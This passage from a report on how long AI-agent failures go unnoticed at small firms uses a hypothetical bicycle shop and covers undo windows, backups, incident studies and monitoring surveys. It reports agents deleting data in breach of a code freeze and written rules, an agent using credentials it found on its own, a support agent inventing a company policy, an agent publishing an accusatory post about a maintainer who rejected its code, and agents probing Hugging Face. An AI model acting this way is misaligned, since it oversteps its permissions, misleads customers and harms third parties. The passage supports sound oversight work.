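How quickly a firm notices a failure doesn't matter if an agent can do serious harm by using a permission once and the action can no longer be undone by the time the firm could realistically notice. The bicycle shop should assume that noticing takes at least 64 hours, the length of its weekend, and longer over holidays.

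| What the agent can do | Undo window | Still open after a weekend? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete records and every backup of them | None | No |
| Delete records that the host keeps for another 48 hours | 48 hours | No |
| Delete records that a separate backup keeps for 30 days | 30 days | Yes |
| Make payments that settle at once | None | No |
| Prepare payments that the owner releases | Until the owner releases them | Yes |
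| Send emails to customers | None | No |

Emails are a partial exception. Nobody can unsend one, but a single email with the wrong delivery date does little harm, so it still helps to notice the mistake before the agent has sent forty. An email that sends one customer's personal details to another does its harm immediately, and noticing it afterwards only lets the organisation apologise.

The shop's invoice agent is safer than it might seem because the owner has to release each payment. But an owner who sees only names and sums will probably release a payment with the wrong bank details, and the undo window will close unused.

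People easily underestimate what an agent can do, because in practice it has the permissions of every credential it can find, including a password in an old file on the same computer. ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes Crane's reply to critics who said that PocketOS had allowed its agent too much access: "Didn't give it access, it found it". Many agents also have permissions that their task doesn't require. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes when the professor asked it to renumber some pages, a task that doesn't require permission to delete the only copy of anything.

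Telling an agent not to do something is a much weaker safeguard than withholding the permission. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, and Crane had given his agent written rules against destructive commands, but both men's agents deleted data anyway. For actions that can't be undone, the firm can withhold the permission, delay the action so that there is time to cancel it, or require a person's approval first.

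### Whether backups are enough

Good backups mostly protect a firm against deletions. Lemkin and Crane got their data back because a copy existed, and a recent copy on a separate system would have saved nearly everything in the other two cases. But many firms wrongly believe they have such a copy.

Often the copy is stored too close to the original. The developer with the 48,000 files kept the project's history where the agent could damage it. Large companies have the same problem even without agents. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud deleted the data of a $124 billion fund. Copies in other Google regions did not prevent the loss, and the fund recovered only because it also had a backup with another company.

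Customers can't rely on a host's own emergency copies. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer deleted the wrong disk with the same command that Crane's agent later used (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway then recovered PocketOS's data after the same kind of deletion, so a customer could hardly have known in advance whether deleted data could be recovered.

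Whether deleted data can be recovered also depends on how it was deleted. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a post on Railway's help forum, docrocket-mad asked for help about 20 minutes after a command had wiped a small education business's bookings, customer list and financial records. docrocket-mad did not say whether a person or an agent ran the command, but had read about PocketOS's recovery and hoped for the same. The answer was that Railway's emergency copies protect against the loss of a whole disk. The command had emptied the database but left the disk intact, so Railway could not reverse the deletion.

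Backups also fail without anyone noticing, as TV4's did, and as the one in Wu's study did for 60 days. The only way to be sure a backup works is to restore something from it. Even a working backup has its own undo window, which is how long it keeps copies. If it keeps them for 30 days and an agent slowly corrupts the customer list, every copy will contain some of the corruption 30 days after it began. Detection latency therefore matters again, because the firm has to notice within those 30 days to recover a clean list.

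Restoring a backup doesn't make up for the time a firm has already spent without its data, which for PocketOS's customers included a busy Saturday. It also can't recall a payment or an email, and it would not have reduced either of the two runaway bills.

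## How long silent failures have lasted

When a failure's harm builds up over days, it matters a great deal how long the failure goes unnoticed, but hardly anyone publishes this figure for AI agents. The most detailed record comes from Wu, who runs a personal assistant on a single Mac and analysed 22 silent failures discovered in it over eight weeks. The shortest lasted hours and the longest 60 days. In a set of climate research agents, two faults lasted more than a year.

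### Twenty-two failures in one assistant

The assistant has about 40 scheduled jobs, which collect notes, use language models to summarise them, and send the results to its user over WhatsApp and Discord. One person runs the system, with Anthropic's Claude as a programming assistant, so the set-up is closer to a small firm's than a large company's. It is also checked far more thoroughly than most small firms' software, with 4,286 automated tests of the code and 827 further checks on how the system is configured and running. All of these tests and checks gave normal results during most of the failures.

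Wu reports that the silent failures in the study lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, but gives no median. The set also includes a nine-hour outage, which falls outside that range. The study covers only silent failures that affected the live system between 9 April and 2 June 2026 and have a complete written analysis. The assistant had been running only since early March, so none of them could have gone unnoticed for much more than three months.

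The study sorts the failures by how the error escaped notice:

| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| The live computer behaved differently from the one used for testing | 1, plus 6 lesser events | Hours to weeks |
| The code relied on an assumption that was false in practice | 4 | Days |
| Software discarded the error or removed the useful part of the message | 5 | Hours to days |
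| The system turned the error into a believable falsehood | 4 | Hours to days |
| Someone skipped a step, or the tools for finding faults were blocked | 8 | Up to 60 days |

Wu tested the software on Linux, where everything worked, but ran it on a Mac. One protective program relied on "timeout", a small Linux tool that Macs lack, so on the Mac it reported that every tool was unavailable.

Some of the messages were wrong because the software assumed that a model's answer would always have its parts in a fixed order, one per line. It found the title and the other parts by counting lines. When the model occasionally left a line out, every later line moved up by one, and the user received messages with a row of separator characters instead of a title. The tests missed this because whoever wrote them had made the same assumption.

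The software could also discard an error. This kind of failure is given as lasting hours to days overall, but 67 of the system's own checks did nothing for months. The program that ran them looked for each check's instructions under one heading, but these 67 had theirs under another, so it ran an empty instruction each time and recorded a pass. Wu discovered the problem after deliberately breaking something to test a new check, which still passed.

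Skipped steps and blocked tools are the largest group. One daily analysis was written, tested and installed but never ran, because nobody had added the line that would start it. In another case, the agent recorded a finished task in HEARTBEAT.md, a filename that the surrounding software reserves for its own use. When that file contains any text, the model is instructed to reply with a fixed code word if nothing needs attention, and another part of the software deletes the code word from outgoing messages. For 13 hours, everyone who wrote to the assistant got an empty reply, although each part was working as designed.

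The 60-day backup failure belongs to the same group. The Mac's privacy protection blocked scheduled programs from using the external disk. It also blocked the tools meant to find the cause, which returned empty results that the diagnostic software recorded as normal. Wu ruled out six other explanations before finding the blocked attempts in the Mac's security log.

The longest failures were not in complicated code but in the connections between simple parts, such as a list of jobs and the schedule that was meant to start them. A small firm's agent consists largely of such connections, between a mailbox, an accounting program and a courier's website that different companies maintain. Ordinary programming mistakes were shorter-lived, because a test or the next run exposed them.

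### Errors that become believable falsehoods

When ordinary software meets an error, it usually stops or displays a message. A language model can carry on writing. In a plausible failure, which Wu calls "fail-plausible", the agent turns an error into fluent, believable, false output, and no usable warning reaches anyone. The best example is the night the assistant invented a crisis at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models:

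1. A nightly job went through about 290 notes in batches and asked a language model to pick out the interesting points, or "signals", from each batch. A second request would then ask for themes that connected them.
2. Some text from the web contained a malformed character. The program failed halfway through writing its request to the model, so the request went out incomplete.
3. The receiving software rejected it with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON", meaning that it could not read the request.
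4. The job printed this message to the same output channel as its results. The next program treated everything on that channel as results, and saved the error messages as signals.
5. The second request therefore gave the model a collection of error messages and asked it to find themes. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
6. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

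No test failed and no alarm went off. The most important repair was a three-character change that sends error messages to a separate channel.

The other three cases were similar. In one, the system stored an automatic alert in the chat history as if it were an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied that it had received a follow-up task and told the user to give a scheduling program full disk access. In another, the model received a list of relevant research papers and announced a software release that had never happened.

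In the remaining case, when a language model failed to produce a weekly review, a simple fallback program filled the page with leftover headings and recorded that the model had written it. The page looked good enough to pass casual inspection for weeks, again longer than the range in the table.

A small firm's agent could easily give a false answer that sounds plausible. Suppose a courier's tracking page returns an error and a bicycle shop's email agent tells a customer, "Your parcel is at the depot and will arrive on Thursday." The customer has no reason to complain before Thursday, so the invented answer delays the complaint that would have exposed the fault.

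An owner can't rely on an agent to point out that its data is wrong. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested this by giving agents faulty tools. When a tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of 936 trials. When it returned a plausible wrong value, they did so in only 58.8% of 374 trials, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 71%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials in which the tool had worked, so some of the wrong values they seemed to catch may have been false alarms that happened to be right. In the Hugging Face case, the data even contained the words "HTTP Error", but they appeared where the news should have been.

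### Who noticed

A person reading the assistant's output noticed roughly 70% of the 22 failures. This is much higher than the 38.3% of generative AI incidents that people were first to report at Microsoft, which is expected because the study includes only silent failures. The remarks that led to a discovery were ordinary, such as "this digest looks shallow" and "didn't receive yesterday's analysis". The automated tests found almost none of the failures, partly because Wu's selection left out those that a test caught straight away.

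Midway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the system's existing configuration checks could have caught each one beforehand. They could not have fully caught any of them, though they could have given a partial warning of two. Twelve of the 15 involved a kind of fault that nobody had thought to check for. The checks added afterwards at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the 15. A firm that adds a check after every failure should therefore expect fewer repeats, but it will still need another way to catch new kinds of failure.

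A mistake can also recur if the firm corrects it only where it was first found. The operators once added a missing line to a single program. Two days later, an automatic editing tool made the same mistake in eight others, and a safeguard skipped the affected step in all eight without raising an alarm.

Wu relies on half an hour of reading each week to find new kinds of failure, with no programming allowed during that time. The reader looks at how many alerts are noise, how late messages arrive, how much information they contain and how good the answers are. The reader continued to find more this way than the automatic checks did.

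A weekly reading alone, though, would leave a fault running for 3.5 days on average, even if it caught every fault. Many of these failures ended sooner, probably because the user also received the digests every day. No one reads the output of the bicycle shop's invoice agent every day.

These numbers may not be typical, because they come from one system on one computer. Wu warns that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive operator. The operator and Claude built the system together and also classified its failures, and nobody else checked the classification. Claude also drafted the paper, although the incident reports are public. The numbers exclude failures that nobody has found yet.

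Two of these limits suggest that failures would go unnoticed for longer in an ordinary small firm. A less attentive owner would notice the same faults later, and any failures still undiscovered can only add long cases to the list. The number of failures is harder to generalise, because an assistant that has 40 jobs and an owner who keeps rebuilding it probably breaks in more ways than three agents that nobody changes.

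### Faults that lasted more than a year

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) found 170 silent failures in 1,030 recorded runs of agents built with seven frameworks. In these failures, an agent's work could pass its tests but lack a necessary security measure. The runs were experiments, so they cannot show how long such a gap would last in a working business.

Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) give some durations in *From FAIR to AWARE*, which proposes AWARE, a way of labelling scientific data so that agents can use it safely. To support the proposal, they describe 28 incidents from four agent systems that their group built between 2023 and 2026, mostly for climate research. The two longest-lasting incidents were in ClimSight, which answers questions about the climate of a particular place.

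A fault in ClimSight lasted about 14 months. The program looked up temperatures in a table that numbers longitudes from 0 to 360, but it used the common convention of negative longitudes for places west of Greenwich. For each of those places, it picked the nearest longitude in the table, which was close to 0. A question about New York would have returned temperatures from eastern Spain. The temperatures were believable and nothing crashed, so the fault remained until someone inspected the code.

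The other failure, in ClimSight, lasted more than two years. ClimSight sent latitude and longitude in the wrong order to a database of plants and animals, so it received lists of species from the wrong part of the world. When someone asked about a garden far from the sea, the list included a deep-sea fish, and the model's output included the explanation that the fish "signals proximity to marine systems". People had repeatedly looked over such answers without noticing the error. Again, someone eventually found the mistake in the code.

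Ordinary programming errors caused both faults, but in the second, the language model generated an explanation for the result, which made it harder to question. This is much the same as a plausible failure, except that it began with wrong data instead of an error message.

For 12 of the 28 incidents, Kuznetsov and colleagues include a specific note on how the failure came to light:

| What exposed the failure | Incidents |
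|---|---|
| A trial or benchmark that tested the agent on set questions | 3 |
| Someone reading logs or records of past sessions | 3 |
| A developer noticing a pattern or inspecting the code | 3 |
| An audit that deliberately looked for faults | 2 |
| Someone reading the agent's final answer | 1 |

The notes contain no mention of an alarm from the running system. In one case, ClimSight's scientific literature search had broken, and users saw the message "no relevant documents found". The log contained 28 identical errors by the time anyone read it. The same could happen to the bicycle shop if a failed stock look-up returned "no items need reordering".

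Kuznetsov and colleagues chose the incidents as illustrations and warn against inferring rates from them. The two durations are useful mainly as evidence that failures can last that long. They exceed the 60 days in the personal assistant partly because ClimSight had been running since 2023 and the assistant was about three months old. ClimSight's developers had also kept few formal logs.

### Thirty-six public incidents

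Bajaj draws on many organisations and gives a general definition of the problem. A system has "evaluation blindness" towards a failure if every measurement in use stays within its normal range during the failure.

The blindness is incidental if the firm could bring δ to 1 by making another measurement from the information it already has, and structural if no such measurement exists. The blindness to the shop's wrong delivery dates is incidental, because the log holds the courier's data next to each reply and a program could compare the two. If the courier's data were wrong, the blindness would be structural, and the shop would have to find out another way, such as from a customer.

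Bajaj then collected 50 incidents. Fourteen are composites, made up from patterns in company failures, and the other 36 come from court documents, regulators, company reports, academic papers and the press. Of the 36 real ones, 19 (53%) were silent, and the median time to detection was 72 hours. The times differ greatly by type of failure:

| What failed | Real incidents | Silent | Median time to detection |
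|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as an overloaded server | 4 | 0 | 2 hours |
| The link between a model and the software around it | 10 | 4 | 48 hours |
| Safety or legal compliance, such as leaked personal data | 13 | 8 | 72 hours |
| The model's behaviour, which changed without notice | 4 | 2 | 120 hours |
| The measurements meant to reveal other failures | 5 | 5 | 720 hours |

The order is believable, because an overloaded server produces errors that standard monitoring picks up, while a broken measurement keeps producing numbers that look normal. Some rows have only four or five incidents, so the exact medians mean little. The 53% of incidents that were silent includes five measurement failures, which are silent by definition. Without them, the share is 45% (14 of 31).

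The overall median is also hard to square with the study's definition of a silent incident, which is one that came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks to months later. If more than half of the incidents had taken weeks to come to light, the median would be weeks too, not three days, so some of the "silent" incidents must have come to light much sooner. For example, Bajaj labels a change in GPT-4's behaviour in March 2023 as silent, but developers were discussing it on forums after about a week. The label seems to describe how people found out more than how long they took.

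Bajaj alone estimated the times. An engineer independently sorted 20 of the incidents into the same types, which supports the categories but not the time estimates. Incidents that end up in court documents are usually serious, so the set probably leaves out many small failures that nobody investigated.

Many of the incidents also have little to do with unattended agents. One involves a lawyer whose court filing cited cases that ChatGPT had invented, and another involves Samsung employees who leaked personal data through the same chatbot. A third involves the Post Office's Horizon system, which was not AI. The median of 72 hours is therefore a rough figure for publicly known failures of AI and similar software, and would be a poor estimate for a ten-person firm's invoice agent.

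### What the large catalogues record

Much larger collections of incidents exist, but the two largest considered here do not record time to detection. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and September 2026. Of these, 285 are responsibly disclosed weaknesses or demonstrations by researchers. Almost none of those 285 involved actual harm, and most involved no ongoing failure that anyone could have noticed.

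The most relevant records are the 92 in which something went wrong without an attacker. In 87 of them, somebody suffered a real consequence. Kumar and colleagues do not record how long each failure lasted before anyone noticed, though they do record details such as how the event became public, how independently the agent acted and whether the harm was real. They work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they declare as a conflict of interest. They also say that the registry cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail.

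*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* draws its 695 cases from two public databases of AI incidents. Of the 152 it classed as undetected, only 38 involved an agent that largely acted on its own. One of the 38 involved Lovable, a service that builds websites and apps on request. Its agent wrote a login check that worked backwards, so it blocked authorised users and admitted unauthorised ones. More than 170 apps went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

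In the other 114 cases, a person was involved at every step. The consultancy Deloitte, for instance, delivered a A$440,000 report to an Australian government department that contained invented references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm spotted them after publication, so apparently no one involved in producing the report had checked the references.

The paper does not classify the failures by how long people took to notice them. Its list of facts that incident databases should record also omits time to detection, though it includes how independently the agent was working, how many actions it had taken since a person was last involved, and whether anyone could undo the result.

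The catalogues also can't show what share of all failures is silent. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in software that passes requests to several AI providers, includes only two silent failures. It says such reports are generally scarce because most organisations have no way to notice silent failures, not because the failures are rare. That seems right, although nobody can tell from the reports alone how many are missing.

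### When outsiders notice first

An agent that deals with the public can cause harm in places its owner isn't watching. Cursor, the company whose coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, also used an agent to answer customer emails under the name "Sam". *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes how Sam told customers who asked about a login fault that it was intentional, because a subscription covered only one device, although no such rule existed. Customers believed the answer because it came from the official support address, and they complained in public and reported cancelling their subscriptions.

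This plausible failure gave customers false information and presented a real fault as company policy, which could have discouraged them from reporting the fault. The bicycle shop's email agent could do the same by inventing a returns rule to explain why a refund hadn't arrived. A customer who accepted the explanation would shop elsewhere next time rather than complain.

The person harmed may also be a stranger to the agent's owner. In February 2026 an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. A volunteer maintainer rejected the code because an AI had written it. The agent then searched for information about the maintainer and published a post accusing him of discrimination, as *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* recounts. The agent's task was to contribute code, so an owner who checked only the code would have seen that it was rejected but missed the post.

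In such a case the victim may know about the failure long before the owner does but not know whom to tell. The bicycle shop's customers know whom to contact, but they need a way to complain that doesn't go through the email agent, such as a phone number that a person answers.

### What to write down after a failure

Better figures will have to come from better incident reports. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what such a report should contain so that someone can work out the cause:

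- **The agent's activity:** what instructions and outside information it received, what it did and, where available, its written reasoning. The report can leave out personal details, but the firm should keep the complete log with times.
- **The system:** the exact model and version, its settings, and links to any public documentation. The developer should also keep a record of changes.
- **The tools:** which ones the agent used, in which version, what they allowed it to do and what access they needed. The firm should keep a record of any errors they returned.

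The log also helps the firm work out when the failure began, but the firm may need to keep its own copy. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default.

The list has no entry for when someone noticed the failure. Wu therefore proposes adding how long the failure was silent and who noticed it. Neither entry requires technical knowledge, so both are among the easiest for a small firm to fill in.

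Exact times are often uncertain, and a form that requires them may lead people to guess. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends that people mark each entry as known, estimated or unknown, report what they reasonably can at first, and add the rest in later reports. The bicycle shop's first report could be this short: "Wrong delivery dates from Thursday 18:10 (known, from the log). First complaint Monday, about 10:00 (estimated). Recognised Tuesday 15:00 (known), by the owner, after three phone calls from customers. Number of customers affected: unknown."

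## How much watching a small organisation can do

In Wu's study, someone reading the personal assistant's output noticed about 70% of the silent failures. In a small firm, the person who would read the output usually has other work to do, and the office is empty for most of the week. Customers and other outsiders notice some of the failures that staff miss, though often late.

### Who looks after security in small firms

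The most detailed recent figures come from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), by the Home Office and DSIT, the UK government's technology department. The research company Ipsos questioned 2,112 UK businesses for it between August and December 2025. The survey is about protection against attacks and data breaches, so it is only indirect evidence of how closely firms watch their agents.

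| Share of businesses with | 1 to 9 staff | 10 to 49 | 50 to 249 | 250 or more | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A board member responsible for cyber security | 29% | 37% | 52% | 68% | 31% |
| An external cyber security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% | 48% |
| Security monitoring of some kind | – | – | 80% | 91% | 48% |
| A formal plan for responding to incidents | 21% | – | 57% | 76% | 25% |
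| A business continuity plan that covers cyber security | 29% | 44% | 73% | 85% | 33% |

Few small firms have a specialist in charge of cyber security. Ipsos asked to speak to the person most responsible for it. In firms with 10 to 49 staff, this was most often an office manager (26%), followed by an unspecified senior manager (18%) or the chief executive (14%). In firms with fewer than ten staff, only 3% of these people had a specific IT role. In large firms, about four in ten were IT directors, managers or technicians.

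The release gives separate monitoring figures only for medium and large firms. But most British businesses have fewer than 50 staff, so the 48% figure for all businesses mostly reflects them. A firm counts as monitoring if it uses a tool such as an intrusion detection system, which looks for signs of a break-in, or monitors its computer users in any way. Neither would normally catch an agent that uses its own credentials to send a customer the wrong delivery date. The share of small firms that monitor their agents is therefore probably well below half.

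The survey's new question about AI is the closest it comes to covering agents. Of the businesses that used AI, were adopting it or were considering it, 24% had security practices for managing its risks, and 31% had no plans to introduce any. The share with practices that cover agents may be lower than 24%, because a rule against pasting customer data into a chatbot would presumably count as a security practice.

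The release also gives no figure for the share of firms with 10 to 49 staff that have a formal incident plan, but it is presumably between the 21% and 57% reported for the neighbouring size groups. Half of firms with 10 to 49 staff have written guidance on whom to notify. In interviews, DSIT and the Home Office found that most plans were incomplete or untested. One small firm kept its plan in the staff handbook and had never tested it. A plan written to deal with hacking could still help when an agent fails, since it might name the person who decides what to do, but it probably doesn't explain how to pause the agent.

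Figures from the US are less detailed. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *2026 Small Business Cybersecurity Awareness & Practices Survey* covered 1,000 leaders of small and medium-sized firms. More than half could not confirm that their firm had a clean security record, and the Alliance concluded that firms were adopting AI faster than setting rules for it. SecureWorld's *Survey Reveals the Top Cybersecurity Risks, Challenges for SMBs* describes the typical "security team" as one IT generalist, an outside provider or an owner with other duties. This description is a journalist's reading of a survey, but it fits the British job titles.

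### The wait until the office opens

Suppose a failure is obvious to anyone present, such as every outgoing email being blank, and is equally likely to start at any moment of the week. Somebody notices at once if it starts during office hours, but otherwise not until the office next opens.

The bicycle shop is open from 9 to 5 on weekdays, so each week has four closed periods of 16 hours and one of 64. The chance that a failure starts in a closed period of L hours is L/168, and it then waits L/2 hours on average. Adding up the five periods gives

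mean wait = (4 × 16² + 64²)/(2 × 168) = 15.2 hours.

This average includes the 24% of failures that start during office hours and have no wait. The others wait 20 hours on average. The weekend makes up half of the closed hours but accounts for 80% of the waiting time, because more failures start during a long closed period than a short one, and they wait longer on average.

One look at the weekend therefore helps more than several during the week:

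| Checks outside office hours | Mean wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 hours | 64 hours |
| Monday to Thursday at 21:00 | 14.1 hours | 64 hours |
| Saturday at 17:00 | 9.5 hours | 40 hours |
| Saturday and Sunday at 9:00 | 7.2 hours | 24 hours |
| Every day at 21:00 | 5.8 hours | 24 hours |

A single check on Saturday afternoon reduces waiting five times as much as four checks on weekday evenings. A check at 1 a.m. on Sunday, the exact middle of the weekend, would reduce it most, but the mean wait would fall only to 9.1 hours, which is too small an improvement to justify checking at that hour.

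Public holidays make the wait longer. In England, a firm that closes at 17:00 on the Thursday before Easter reopens at 9:00 on Tuesday, 112 hours later. A failure during that time begins, on average, 56 hours before the firm reopens.

Agents that run on a schedule need a separate calculation, because their failures don't start at random moments. If the shop's 2 a.m. stock agent first fails on a weekday, staff arrive seven hours later. If it first fails on a Saturday, they arrive 55 hours later, and if on a Sunday, 31 hours later. The average over the seven nights is 17.3 hours. If the shop ran the agent at 10 a.m. on weekdays, someone would be in the office for every run. The shop would lose little by skipping weekend runs if its suppliers don't process orders at weekends.

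These figures are minimums, since few failures are obvious to everyone present. The email agent sent wrong delivery dates from Thursday evening to Tuesday afternoon. The office opened 15 hours after the problem began, but another 102 hours passed before the owner read the replies.

### How long it would take to read everything

The shop's three agents produce far more than the staff can comfortably read. The times per item below are assumed, and invoices arrive only on working days.

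| Output | Items a week | Time to check each | Total a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email replies | 1,400 | 1 minute | 23 hours 20 minutes |
| Supplier invoices | 150 | 2 minutes | 5 hours |
| Nightly purchase orders | 7 sets | 10 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| All three | | | 29 hours 30 minutes |

Checking every email would take about three-quarters of a full-time job, or 35 minutes a day for each of the ten staff if they shared the work equally. Even at 30 seconds an email, it would take almost 18 hours a week in total.

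If the owner can instead spare 20 minutes each working day, those 100 minutes a week would cover about 6% of the reading. If each of the ten staff read for five minutes a day, they would cover 14%, and the reading would continue while the owner was on holiday. However, a mechanic may not know what a correct refund looks like.

The owner also has to choose what to read. If half of the 20 minutes goes on invoices, the owner can check 5 of the day's 30. Suppose that one invoice in a hundred has the wrong bank details and that the owner always spots the error in any invoice checked. By the sampling formula, the owner will take 20 working days on average to find the first error, and by then the agent will have entered about six. Checking all 30 invoices would catch every error before the owner released the payment, but would take an hour a day.

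This problem grows as a firm uses agents more. An agent can answer twice as many emails without anyone at the firm working longer, but reading the answers then takes twice as long. A firm that adopts agents because it is short of staff has few people to check their work.

### Who else might notice

Several outsiders deal with the results of an agent's work, and each sees a different part of it:

| Who | What they see | What they miss | What it costs the shop |
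|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | The replies, parcels and refunds they receive | Errors that haven't affected them yet | Annoyed customers, some of whom leave |
| Suppliers | The orders and payments they receive | Orders that the agent should have sent | Late payments and unwanted deliveries |
| The bank | The account, the name and the sum | The invoice behind the payment | Usually nothing extra, apart from the odd delay to a genuine payment |
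| The agent's vendor | Crashes, error messages and unusual use | Whether an answer is true or follows the shop's rules | Usually part of the subscription, though the vendor may need access to customers' data |
| A managed service provider | Log-ins, permissions and unusual activity | Wrong answers that look normal | A regular fee |

Customers see more of the errors than anyone else. In the earlier example, an owner who read 10 emails a day spotted one in 40 of the wrong replies. If more than one in 40 affected customers phones to complain, the shop will hear about errors more often than the owner spots them. If the staff dismiss the first two calls and act on the third, about one in 13 affected customers must phone for complaints to prompt action as often as the owner spots an error. Customers also start calling only after the promised day has passed.

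Customers are much less useful for catching errors that favour them. Someone who receives a refund twice may keep quiet, so an agent that refunds too much could go unnoticed for a long time. The owner's reading is therefore more valuable for this kind of error than for late parcels.

Suppliers have similar incentives. If the shop pays Hartley Cycles instead of Hartley Cycle Parts, the firm that receives the money has little reason to mention it. The unpaid firm will complain once its invoice is overdue, which may be a month later. A supplier might query an order for 10,000 brake pads, or might gladly fill it. If the stock agent stops ordering altogether, the supplier may assume that the shop has found a better price elsewhere.

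The bank could stop an unusual payment, such as £125,000 from an account that rarely pays out more than £2,000. But it would probably see nothing odd about £1,250 going to the wrong Hartley, since the shop pays both firms regularly and the owner has approved the payment. Banks do hear about security problems from their customers. Of 204 businesses that had reported their most disruptive breach or attack to someone besides an IT provider or a parent company, 26% had told their bank or card company, according to DSIT and the Home Office. This figure doesn't measure how often the bank was the first to notice.

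The agent's vendor has the best chance of spotting a fault that affects many customers, such as an update that makes every agent fail. It has little chance of spotting one that affects only the bicycle shop, because it doesn't know the shop's returns policy. It may also be slow to tell its customers, for commercial reasons or because it is still investigating. Only 12% of firms with fewer than ten staff and 22% of those with 10 to 49 formally review the security risks from their immediate suppliers. So most of these firms have probably never asked their vendor what it monitors or how it would contact them on a Saturday.

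A managed service provider looks after other firms' computers for a fee. Smaller organisations told DSIT and the Home Office that one big advantage of using one was having someone who could monitor their systems and act outside working hours. This could remove much of the 15.2-hour wait, but only for failures the provider is looking for, and a contract to watch for hackers may not cover an agent.

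Huntress' *AI Security Best Practices for MSPs* describes what a provider could do if its contract covered agents. The provider would keep a list of each client's agents and their permissions, and learn each agent's normal hours, number of requests and use of data. It would raise an alert when an agent did something unusual, such as connecting to a new system. Each agent would have one named person responsible for its business purpose and another for its technology, and alerts would go to someone able to stop the agent. Huntress sells monitoring to these providers, and the page gives recommendations but no results.

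This would catch a stock agent that suddenly started reading customer records. It would miss the wrong delivery dates, because the agent sent the usual number of emails at the usual times through the usual account. Huntress also recommends reviewing each agent's access at least every quarter. Excessive permissions found only at a quarterly review would go unnoticed for about six and a half weeks on average, even if the reviewer missed nothing.

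### Whether small firms notice later than large ones

Small firms seem likely to notice failures later, since they have less monitoring and fewer people on duty at night. None of the surveys and incident collections discussed so far compares how long small and large firms take to notice agent failures. The British survey measures recovery time only from when the firm identifies a breach, so it leaves out the time the breach went unnoticed.

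There is some indirect evidence that smaller firms notice fewer of the attacks against them. In the survey, 42% of firms with fewer than ten staff and 46% of those with 10 to 49 had identified a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 69% of large firms. DSIT and the Home Office suggest that smaller firms may be worse at identifying attacks because their monitoring is less sophisticated. That may explain part of the gap, but a company with 500 inboxes also receives more fraudulent emails than one with 10, so it would report more attacks even if both were equally good at spotting them.

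Among firms that had identified a breach or attack, the share that suffered a harmful outcome, such as losing money or access to files, did not differ by size. This is weak evidence against small firms noticing breaches much later, since late detection might lead to more harmful outcomes. However, most of the reported attacks were unsuccessful fraudulent emails, and the figures would not include breaches that small firms never noticed.

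Small firms have one advantage, which is that the owner is close to the work. At the bicycle shop, the same person may hear a customer complain, release the payments and know both Hartleys by their first names. In a large company, the complaint goes to a call centre, the payment to the finance department and the log to IT, and each may have too little information to recognise the fault. But the advantage depends heavily on one person and disappears when the owner goes away for a fortnight.

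Large companies with plenty of specialists can also be slow to notice failures. OpenAI took over a week to realise that its own agent was behind a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, according to The News International's *How did OpenAI miss its own agent going rogue?* (2026). Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) traces the agents' activity back to May. SANS, a company that trains security staff, describes what appears to be the same intrusion from the victim's side. The monitoring software raised alerts but gave them the wrong severity, and because it was a weekend, no one on call received a message. A single unusual incident shows that a large staff does not guarantee quick detection, but it is little evidence of how the typical large firm performs.

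Size probably does affect how quickly an organisation finds failures that someone has to spot by reading. A company with ten times the bicycle shop's staff and email, where people also read 5% of the replies, would find the same fault in about one day instead of ten. But its agent would send ten times as many wrong replies a day, so each firm would have sent about 40 by the time someone noticed.

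## What people notice when they check an agent's work

In several experiments from 2026, people who checked carefully caught roughly half of the faults, and people who were clicking through a long series of requests caught about one in seven. The chance that a reviewer spots a fault, written as s in the formulas for detection latency, was therefore much lower than 1. A common argument for letting agents run unattended is that a reviewer will catch any fault at the next review, which would be true only if s were 1.

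Many companies depend on such reviews. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed the builders of 86 agent systems in use or on trial. Of the 60 who reported how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68% said ten or fewer. Of the 31 who reported how they checked output, 74% relied on people to judge whether it was correct. Respondents could name several methods, and the next most common was using another language model as the judge, at 52%. The answers date from July to October 2025, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating them as fixed rates. Longer runs have probably become more common since.

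A limit that brings a person in after ten steps is also little help with a simple agent. The bicycle shop's email agent looks up an order and sends a reply, so it finishes in two or three steps.

### Code that passes its checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew some Python to have a coding agent write six small programs. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent before handing it over. They also had to run automatic checks and get a pass. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

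For each participant, the agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had an obvious defect, where the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, and the checks passed.

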